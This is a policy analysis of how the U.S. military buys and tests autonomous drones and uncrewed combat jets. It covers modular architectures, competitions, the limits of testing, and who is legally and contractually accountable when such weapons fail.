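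The Pentagon can hold a new drone contest every six months because each drone costs a few thousand dollars and flies once. It can't replace a fleet of jets that often, but it can make parts of a jet replaceable by using what engineers call a modular open architecture.

The buyer first divides the system into parts that it may want to change separately. It then writes an interface standard, a set of rules for the messages that pass between those parts, and requires suppliers to follow it in every contract. The buyer can hold a competition for each part and, if a supplier disappoints, install another company's part without redesigning the rest.

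The Air Force is trying this with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters to strike targets, gather intelligence or jam enemy signals. The service eventually wants about 1,000 of them. The aircraft keeps its safety-critical flight software, while separate "mission autonomy" software decides how to carry out the task with limited direction from a human pilot. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* explains that this separation lets engineers update the mission software quickly without affecting flight safety.

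The government owns the standard that connects the two, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, and has published it. In the Army's NGC2, by contrast, Anduril owns the software that connects everything. But the Air Force will license the mission software, so owning the standard doesn't by itself give it the right to read or repair the code.

Some evidence suggests that the parts are interchangeable. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* describes a flight in which Anduril's jet flew under software from Shield AI and then switched to Anduril's own software in midair. Software from Shield AI and from Collins Aerospace, a subsidiary of RTX, has flown on both jets the Air Force is buying. Military Embedded Systems reported that engineers in the laboratory cut the time needed to replace an operator's interface from four months to under five hours.

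Such switches could make tests much more informative. If two companies' software flies the same mission in the same aircraft on the same afternoon, the weather and the aircraft are nearly identical, so any large difference in the results probably comes from the software. Testers could not make that comparison with a jet whose maker controlled all its software.

### The June 2026 awards

Anduril, General Atomics, Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman took part in the first phase of the aircraft competition. In April 2024 the Air Force paid Anduril and General Atomics to develop and test prototypes. It invited all five companies to bid again for production, and on June 17, 2026, it chose the same two, which had a considerable advantage after two years of paid work developing and flying their designs.

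General Atomics and Anduril will build at least 150 jets by the end of the decade. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, how many each builds will depend partly on how quickly and reliably it delivers. Unlike the Army with the Sergeant York, the Air Force has therefore kept two suppliers competing after the production decision.

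DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026) reports that the prototypes had made their first flights, flown with mission software and carried inert missiles. Carrying an inert missile shows that an aircraft can fly safely with the weapon attached, but not whether the jet and its software would choose the right target.

One General Atomics prototype crashed after takeoff in April because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. The company corrected the software, and flights resumed in May. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the program, said the crash played no part in the production decision. Leaving it out is reasonable if the fix worked. The Air Force could also have given General Atomics more time without stopping the whole program, because it had a second jet.

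For the mission software, the Air Force gave six-year contracts to Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI. It is paying Anduril, Collins and Shield AI to develop their software for six months. It will then keep one or two of them for another six months and choose a main supplier by summer 2027. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* adds that a supplier will receive its full license fee only if its software proves useful in combat and to its operators.

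### Rare failures and unlawful attacks

Short contests are much better at ranking drones than at finding rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 500 sorties has only about a 15 percent chance of appearing in 81 sorties. Yet if 60,000 drones with that fault flew one sortie each, about 120 would fail. Even 81 successes in 81 sorties would show, with 90 percent confidence, only that a drone was at least about 97 percent reliable.

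Attacks on the wrong target are even harder to find in a contest. The organizers of the second contest said that drones would have an advantage if they could recognize targets automatically or search an area by themselves. A company can demonstrate either ability in a few flights, but measuring how often a drone mistakes a civilian truck for a military one takes many flights among both kinds of truck, in different light and weather. A drone may also score well because it spends little time checking its target and so attacks quickly.

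Neros told Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*, that a human operator still selects the target for its winning drone, which then flies itself to the target. If later contests reward drones that choose their own targets, testers will need separate trials in which the correct action is sometimes not to attack.

Realistic jamming is also hard to arrange in the United States. Test ranges need permission from civilian regulators to transmit signals that might disrupt aircraft or phones, and organizers told industry in a briefing that they had no quick solution. This is a serious gap because jamming defeated Anduril's early Ghost drones in Ukraine.

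### Faults between the parts

Two parts can each work well alone and still fail together. In a June 2025 accident, L3Harris's software tried to steer a drone boat away from the vessel towing it, which shows how dangerous such a mismatch can be. An interface standard can ensure that the software and the aircraft exchange messages correctly, but not that the software's assumptions about the aircraft are right. Software tuned for one jet might command a turn that the other jet makes more slowly.

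Every replaceable part also increases the number of combinations to test. Two aircraft and six possible software suppliers make 12 combinations, and testing each one 45 times would take 540 flights. The Air Force can reduce the testing by buying only a few of the combinations, but this limits its freedom to switch suppliers.

Separate purchases also change who is responsible for making the system work. The Air Force can demand that a company fix a complete aircraft it sold, but when the Air Force buys the parts separately, it needs its own engineers to find out which part is at fault. The Army hired Boeing to integrate Future Combat Systems because it lacked such engineers. Modular buying can therefore replace dependence on a supplier with dependence on government expertise, which the Pentagon has repeatedly cut.

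### Conditions for a useful competition

Competition strengthens testing most when people without a stake in the program do the scoring, testers share the results, a second supplier can afford to stay ready to take over, and the contest is repeated.

The drone contests partly meet the condition on scoring. Troops fly the drones in the final and have no obvious reason to favor one company. But the officials in charge also have a target of buying 200,000 drones, so they have some interest in finding that the drones are good enough. When asked about the pace of change, the program said it was happy with a "60 percent solution" that it could improve later. Accepting that may be right in an emergency, but the officials who make that choice should not also decide whether a drone has passed.

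Other buyers can see who won from a public ranking, but to learn from the contest they would also need a record of each failure, the conditions and the software version. Companies may object that such records would reveal their designs to competitors. The Pentagon could share the full records among government testers and give each company only its own records and the average for the others.

Keeping a second supplier costs money. The Air Force aims to pay less than about $30 million per jet, so 150 jets would cost up to $4.5 billion. If dividing the work between two factories raised the price by 5 percent, the Air Force would pay an extra $225 million. Drone contests are fairly cheap. At $5,000 each, 120 drones from each of the 19 finalists would cost about $11 million, compared with roughly $282 million in planned orders. The greater burden is on troops, who need training, manuals and spare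 parts for every design. Burkardt gave this as the reason for choosing several winners per mission instead of dozens.

West and Metz (2026), in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, told the Senate that the maximum number of winners would also fall, from 12 companies in the first phase to about three to five in the fourth. Larger orders should lower the price, which the Pentagon hopes to cut from $5,000 to about $3,000 per drone. But Neros alone received orders for 14,000 of the roughly 60,000 drones after the second contest. A company that loses two or three rounds may run out of money before it can try again. The Pentagon expects the contests to end in 2027. If it then buys only from the last winners, it could come to depend on them, which the program was meant to prevent.

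The Air Force faces a similar risk. It won't let other companies compete to build the first type of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, but up to six designs could advance in the competition under way for the next type (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead in Air Force's next*). Anduril could also become the main software supplier while building one of the two jets, which would make its rival's aircraft dependent on Anduril's software.

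The Air Force can order software from any of the six companies during their contracts, and it plans to compare their products in a large fly-off after about three years. The fly-off will be a real contest only if the losing companies keep improving their software until then. They are unlikely to do so for long without other customers or money from the Air Force.

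## Who answers when an autonomous weapon fails, 1988 to 2026

A company whose drone does badly in a contest loses orders, but that doesn't help a soldier or civilian the drone has already hit by mistake. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't settle who is to blame for such a mistake. Toh and Ayoub call for guidance on how to divide responsibility among operators, commanders and the companies that develop the technology. A company may have to answer to a court, to the Pentagon under its contract, to Congress and its auditors, or to the public. A shortage of suppliers affects each of these forms of accountability differently.

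### The government contractor defense

In April 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he couldn't get out. Boyle's father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing that the escape hatch opened outward, against the pressure of the water, and that other equipment blocked its handle. A jury awarded him $725,000.

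The law generally doesn't let service members or their families sue the government over injuries in the course of military service, so the company was the only realistic target. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that the company might be protected too. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that state law can't make a contractor liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

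- the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
- the equipment conformed to them, and
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government didn't.

Congress has kept the government immune from lawsuits over officials' discretionary decisions, which often include the choice of a military design. Scalia reasoned that suing the company for following the design could undermine that immunity. The company therefore has to show that an official considered the feature in question. Scalia added the duty to warn because a company that faced no penalty for hiding a danger would have a reason to hide it, since disclosing it might lose the company the contract.

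The government contractor defense would not usually protect the makers of some products. An official who orders a stock helicopter by model number hasn't decided which way the hatch should open. If the government buys an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the maker can meet the contract and still add a safety feature that state law requires.

Justice William Brennan, dissenting, warned that approval might be no more than a "rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. He also objected that the defense would cover even a blatant defect, as long as the contractor had missed it. This is a serious weakness for testing, because the duty to warn penalizes a company that hides a danger it knows about, but not one that never ran the trial that could have revealed it.

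### What later courts have required

Courts have since refused the government contractor defense to companies that couldn't show real government involvement in the design. 3M and a company it bought sold the Army an earplug that veterans blamed for their hearing loss. 3M said the earplug followed the military's specifications and testing, according to the Star Tribune's *Judge rules against key 3M defense in earplug lawsuit*. Judge Casey Rodgers rejected the defense in July 2020, finding no evidence that the Army had "actually participated in discretionary design decisions," as quoted in *Judge rejects 3M's government contractor defense* (2020) by Seeger Weiss, a plaintiffs' law firm. In a case about flood damage from Hurricane Katrina, Judge Jerry Smith of a federal appeals court ruled against an engineering contractor because the specifications for its work were not reasonably precise.

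The most important recent ruling arose from a 2016 bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. A Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, blew himself up, killing five people. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted the bomber, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army investigated and found Fluor primarily responsible. The company had let the man check out tools he didn't need for his job, which he used to build the bomb, and had failed to escort him off the base.

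Lower courts threw out Hencely's lawsuit because the military had been in command of a combat operation. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them 6–3. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the *Boyle* defense protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct that the lawsuit challenges, so working in a war zone isn't enough. Hencely still has to prove that Fluor was negligent.

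Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, argued that state courts should not regulate security on a base in an active war zone, and that the trial would inevitably examine the military's decision to employ Afghans. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress could block such suits by law, as it has for contractors in atomic weapons testing, or could limit contractors' protection further.

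The Supreme Court also ruled against GEO Group, a detention contractor, on a point of procedure. The Court held that a contractor that says it did only what the government validly authorized can raise that as a defense but isn't immune from being sued. If a judge rejects the defense before trial, the company can't appeal until the case is over, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable*. More companies may therefore have to hand over internal documents, which in a weapons case could include test results that nobody outside the company has seen.

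### A drone that attacks the wrong truck

Suppose the Army buys a drone whose maker developed the recognition software with investors' money. In combat the drone mistakes a truck full of American soldiers for an enemy vehicle and attacks it. An injured soldier sues the company. The contractor defense would depend on what the Army had approved:

| What the Army approved | What the soldier says was wrong | Likely result |
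|---|---|---|
| A catalog product, ordered by model number | The software confuses two kinds of truck | The defense fails, as for the stock helicopter |
| A required accuracy of 95 percent, with the method left to the company | The software confuses two kinds of truck | The defense probably fails, as for the air conditioner |
| A rule that the drone attacks when it is 80 percent sure, after officials reviewed the risks | 80 percent is too low | The defense probably succeeds, if the company disclosed the dangers it knew about |

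The government can approve a product's specifications without designing the product. Scalia wrote that a design may reflect an official's judgment even if the contractor developed it. This rule is hard to apply to software that learns from examples, because no engineer wrote a description of an enemy truck that an official could have approved. Officials could approve the training images, the test results or the level of certainty required before an attack. A company would presumably argue that approving a test report was enough, but courts haven't settled whether it is.

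A single mistake also doesn't prove that the drone fell short of its specifications. A drone that meets a 95 percent standard still makes about five mistakes in 100 attempts. To show that this drone did worse, the soldier would need records of many attempts, which only the company and the Army are likely to have. Hencely could rely on a detailed Army investigation. After an accident involving software, a soldier would need an equally good investigation, with a record of the drone's sensor data and software version.

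A company that uses the new contract routes to sell its software as a commercial product avoids certifying its costs, but it has a harder time arguing in court that the government chose the design. It therefore has less legal protection than a traditional contractor that builds to detailed military drawings.

The soldier's claim could still fail for other reasons. The company could blame the accident on a commander who sent the drone to a road that friendly troops were using. After *Hencely*, that defense might block a claim about the commander's decision, but not necessarily one about the company's software. The government can also refuse to release military secrets, and a judge may dismiss a case that can't be tried fairly without them.

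A foreign civilian would have even less chance. The law that allows some lawsuits against the U.S. government excludes claims over wartime combat or injuries abroad. The civilian would therefore also have to sue the company, probably in an American court and possibly under another country's law. Otherwise, civilian victims depend on an ad hoc system of compensation, as Toh and Ayoub point out.

Market structure affects who ends up paying. The law firm Bracewell (2026) suggested that contractors might build the new liability into their prices or their insurance. A contractor with rivals can pass on only part of that cost without losing the sale, but a sole supplier can pass on more, or insist that the government cover its liability, which the law allows for some unusually hazardous work. Taxpayers would then pay for the company's mistakes, and the company would have less reason to prevent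 them. A small start-up, by contrast, may go bankrupt before it pays anyone.

### What the Pentagon can do under the contract

The Pentagon, unlike victims, is a party to the contract, so it doesn't have to overcome the contractor defense. Its simplest remedy is to reject a faulty product and withhold payment until the supplier fixes it.

Under the government's standard purchasing clauses, once the government accepts a product, it can generally act only on fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, hidden defects or a breach of warranty. A hidden defect is one that a reasonable inspection would have missed. Cutting back on tests can therefore deprive the Pentagon of legal rights as well as information. If a routine winter trial would have shown that a drone can't recognize trucks in snow, the supplier can argue that the defect was never hidden. Other transaction agreements contain these clauses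 only if the two sides negotiate them.

A warranty can extend the buyer's rights, but only to cover what it promises. Ford's warranty on the Sergeant York covered the gun's specifications, not its performance in battle. For a drone, a useful warranty would set a maximum error rate in stated conditions, including jamming and bad weather, and specify who pays for new tests after an update. Companies will charge for that risk, and some start-ups can't afford to take it.

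The Pentagon has won better terms where it had a choice of supplier. With six companies competing to supply software for its uncrewed jets, it tied part of the license fee to results. Lockheed Martin, the only maker of the F-35, could earn incentive fees even when readiness fell short. Two programs don't prove that bargaining power shapes contracts, but the difference fits that explanation.

### Fraud and exclusion

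A supplier that lies faces a much heavier penalty. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money owes three times the government's loss, plus fines. Reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowledge. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, which matters because a company's own engineers may be the only people who know about a fault. The act also covers money paid under other transaction agreements.

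Rigged competition can violate it too. Toh and Ayoub cite a $4.3 million settlement that resolved allegations of noncompetitive bids by the computer maker Dell and the reseller Iron Bow.

But the act punishes companies only for dishonesty, even when their products fail. A company that says its software is 95 percent accurate hasn't lied if the software reached 95 percent on a clear day in the desert and the contract didn't specify any other test conditions. A company that honestly believes its bad product works isn't liable either.

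Dependence on a supplier can weaken even a good fraud case. The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that a false statement has to matter to the government's decision to pay. If officials know that a product breaks the contract and keep paying in full, that is strong evidence that the breach didn't matter. But a buyer with no alternative may well keep paying even if the breach does matter. The Coast Guard, for instance, was so short of patrol boats that it had trouble taking any out of service to replace the wrong cables.

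The most drastic remedy is to exclude a company from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. Under the rules, exclusion is meant to protect the government, not to punish the company, and officials can make exceptions when they have a compelling reason to keep buying from it.

The Air Force used this remedy in 2003, after Boeing obtained many Lockheed Martin documents during a competition for satellite launches. It suspended three Boeing units from new contracts and moved seven launches to Lockheed. Three years later the two companies combined their launch businesses in United Launch Alliance. From then until SpaceX won certification in 2015, the Air Force had no other company it could move its main satellite launches to.

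Suppose, using invented numbers, that a supplier can save $20 million by skipping tests, with a 50 percent chance that someone later discovers a serious breach. Exclusion would cost the company $300 million in profit. If the Pentagon has a good alternative and would exclude the company in half of such cases, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 × $300 million, or $75 million, which is far more than the company would save. If the Pentagon has no alternative and would exclude the company in only 2 percent of such cases, the expected penalty falls to $3 million, and the same law no longer deters the company from skipping the tests.

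A government can also exclude a supplier for the wrong reasons. The Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic after the company refused to drop its limits on use, not because Claude had failed a test. A supplier that expects to be punished for raising doubts about its own product may keep them to itself.

### Vendors that monitor themselves

Congress and its auditors can hold a supplier to account only if someone has recorded how its product performs. The Defense Innovation Unit tried to create such records with its AI worksheets, which eleven companies tested in 2022. The unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* is best known for describing the Pentagon as "dependent on vendors to self-monitor," but the report as a whole is somewhat more encouraging.

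Several companies gave answers too short to be useful, and one was reluctant to explain how it checked for bias because it feared revealing commercial secrets. The unit promised confidentiality and explained that it wanted the company's performance measures, not its source code, which resolved all of the company's concerns. The company was evidently willing to negotiate over commercial secrecy, at least with a buyer that had the staff to do so.

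The phrase about self-monitoring referred to products already in use. The Pentagon often lacked the people or tools to track their performance, and its customers rarely budgeted for it. The unit knew of no case in which Pentagon staff had been trained to audit an AI system after deployment. Most companies that had deployed systems were slow or hesitant to share how they maintained their models unless the government specifically required it.

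The worksheets were also a modest safeguard. The unit estimated that most would take two to six hours per stage, and it counted the process as a success if problems had been written down, even if no one had solved them. Companies filled in the worksheets about themselves, so the worksheets were not independent assessments. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, told DefenseScoop that military systems have always required independent assessment of companies' claims.

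Even so, the unit noticed that companies that understood the guidelines well tended to perform better overall. It recommended asking bidders for their plans and favoring those with good ones. That is a sensible way to make companies compete on safety, but it does nothing when there is only one bidder. Toh and Ayoub could not find out whether anyone has followed the guidelines since the unit took them off its website.

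Government secrecy limits oversight as well. A 2024 presidential memorandum told agencies to list their high-impact uses of AI in national security, but not to give the list to Congress. Agencies' chief AI officers can waive the memorandum's safeguards for a year at a time and renew the waivers indefinitely. The memorandum doesn't apply to autonomous weapons, though it seems to cover software that only identifies targets. The Trump administration was still considering changes to it in March 2026.

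Auditors have an advantage over contracting officers because they don't have to bargain. The Pentagon's inspector general, for example, obtained the TransDigm cost data that contracting officers had mostly failed to get. But auditors can only recommend, and the Pentagon can take years to act, as it has with the F-35's technical data. The incident repository that a Senate committee proposed would give auditors more information, but it wouldn't make the Pentagon act on what they found.

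### Lobbying and appointments

Suppliers also try to influence the people who oversee them. Toh and Ayoub give lobbying figures for two of the five primes and two newer companies. The last column compares them with each company's defense revenue:

| Company | Lobbying in 2025 | Lobbying per $1 million of defense revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $11.7 million | about $150 |
| RTX | $10.6 million | about $300 |
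| Palantir | $4.4 million | about $4,900 |
| Anduril | $1.7 million | about $1,900 |

Palantir spent about twice as much on lobbying as in 2020 and Anduril about three times as much, while the two primes spent slightly less. The newcomers lobby far more than their defense revenue alone would predict, but some of that lobbying may concern other business, such as Palantir's sales to immigration authorities. A growing company may also be lobbying for contracts it hopes to win. None of these figures shows that lobbying changed a decision about testing.

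The older companies also gain influence from having spread their factories across many congressional districts. A member of Congress who might question a weapon's test results may have constituents who build it. Anduril, based in California, has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and announced plans for more in Ohio and Rhode Island. Separately, AI investors and companies formed a political action committee in August 2025 to oppose candidates who want to slow the deployment of AI.

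Some industry figures now work inside the Pentagon. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became undersecretary of the Army in September 2025, a job that includes overseeing the Army's business operations and acquisition strategy. He promised to give up his remaining Anduril stock and to stay out of most matters that affect the company's financial interests. There is no public evidence that he took part in the Army's later awards to Anduril.

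A promise like Obadal's is easier to keep when the company sells only one product. Anduril supplies the Army with command software, drones and a prototype headset, so an official who avoids every decision about Anduril must also stay out of much of the Army's modernization. Such a promise is even harder to apply to general policies, because a rule on how much testing software needs before soldiers use it would affect Anduril without mentioning it.

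A few months before Obadal's confirmation, the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new Reserve detachment. One was Shyam Sankar of Palantir, and the others came from Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up. They advise on the Army's AI strategy and on how soldiers can use the technology. The Army says the executives will have no part in its contracts with private companies. It gains expertise it badly needs, since it has repeatedly relied on contractors to explain their own products. But Toh and Ayoub worry that the executives' advice could lead the Army to buy more of what their companies sell. Government engineers with no employer to return to would be safer advisers, though they are hard to recruit.

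### Whether a few visible companies are easier to hold responsible

A concentrated market arguably makes blame easier to assign. Reporters, members of Congress and injured soldiers know who Palantir and Anduril are, and both companies care about their reputations. A large company can also afford to pay damages. The earplug litigation supports this view, because hundreds of thousands of veterans had used the same manufacturer's product and could bring similar claims before the same judge. If dozens of small companies had each sold the Army a different earplug, many of the veterans might never have learned who made theirs.

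But the supply chain can be long even when few companies are at the top. Palantir's Maven runs on other companies' AI models, and the Army's new command system combines many vendors' applications. Responsibility can be unclear even when only two companies are involved, as with the IVAS headset. Microsoft designed the hardware, and Anduril took over the contract and the software. Skubisz-Gonzalez (2025) asks in *Has the law of products liability kept up* who would be responsible if the hardware and software failed to work together in the field. An injured soldier might not get enough information in court to find out.

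The Pentagon could make one company answer for the whole product, whoever supplied the parts, but this would help only if the government could tell when that company had failed. The Pentagon tried something similar in the 1990s, when it gave single contractors total responsibility for a system's performance and then cut the staff who could have checked their work.

A company's visibility also gives the public only limited help. Palantir's share price fell after a critical Army memo leaked, which suggests that bad news does hurt a famous company, but only once it becomes public. People outside the government have had even fewer ways to learn how a well-known company's weapons perform since the Pentagon took down its public links to test reports.
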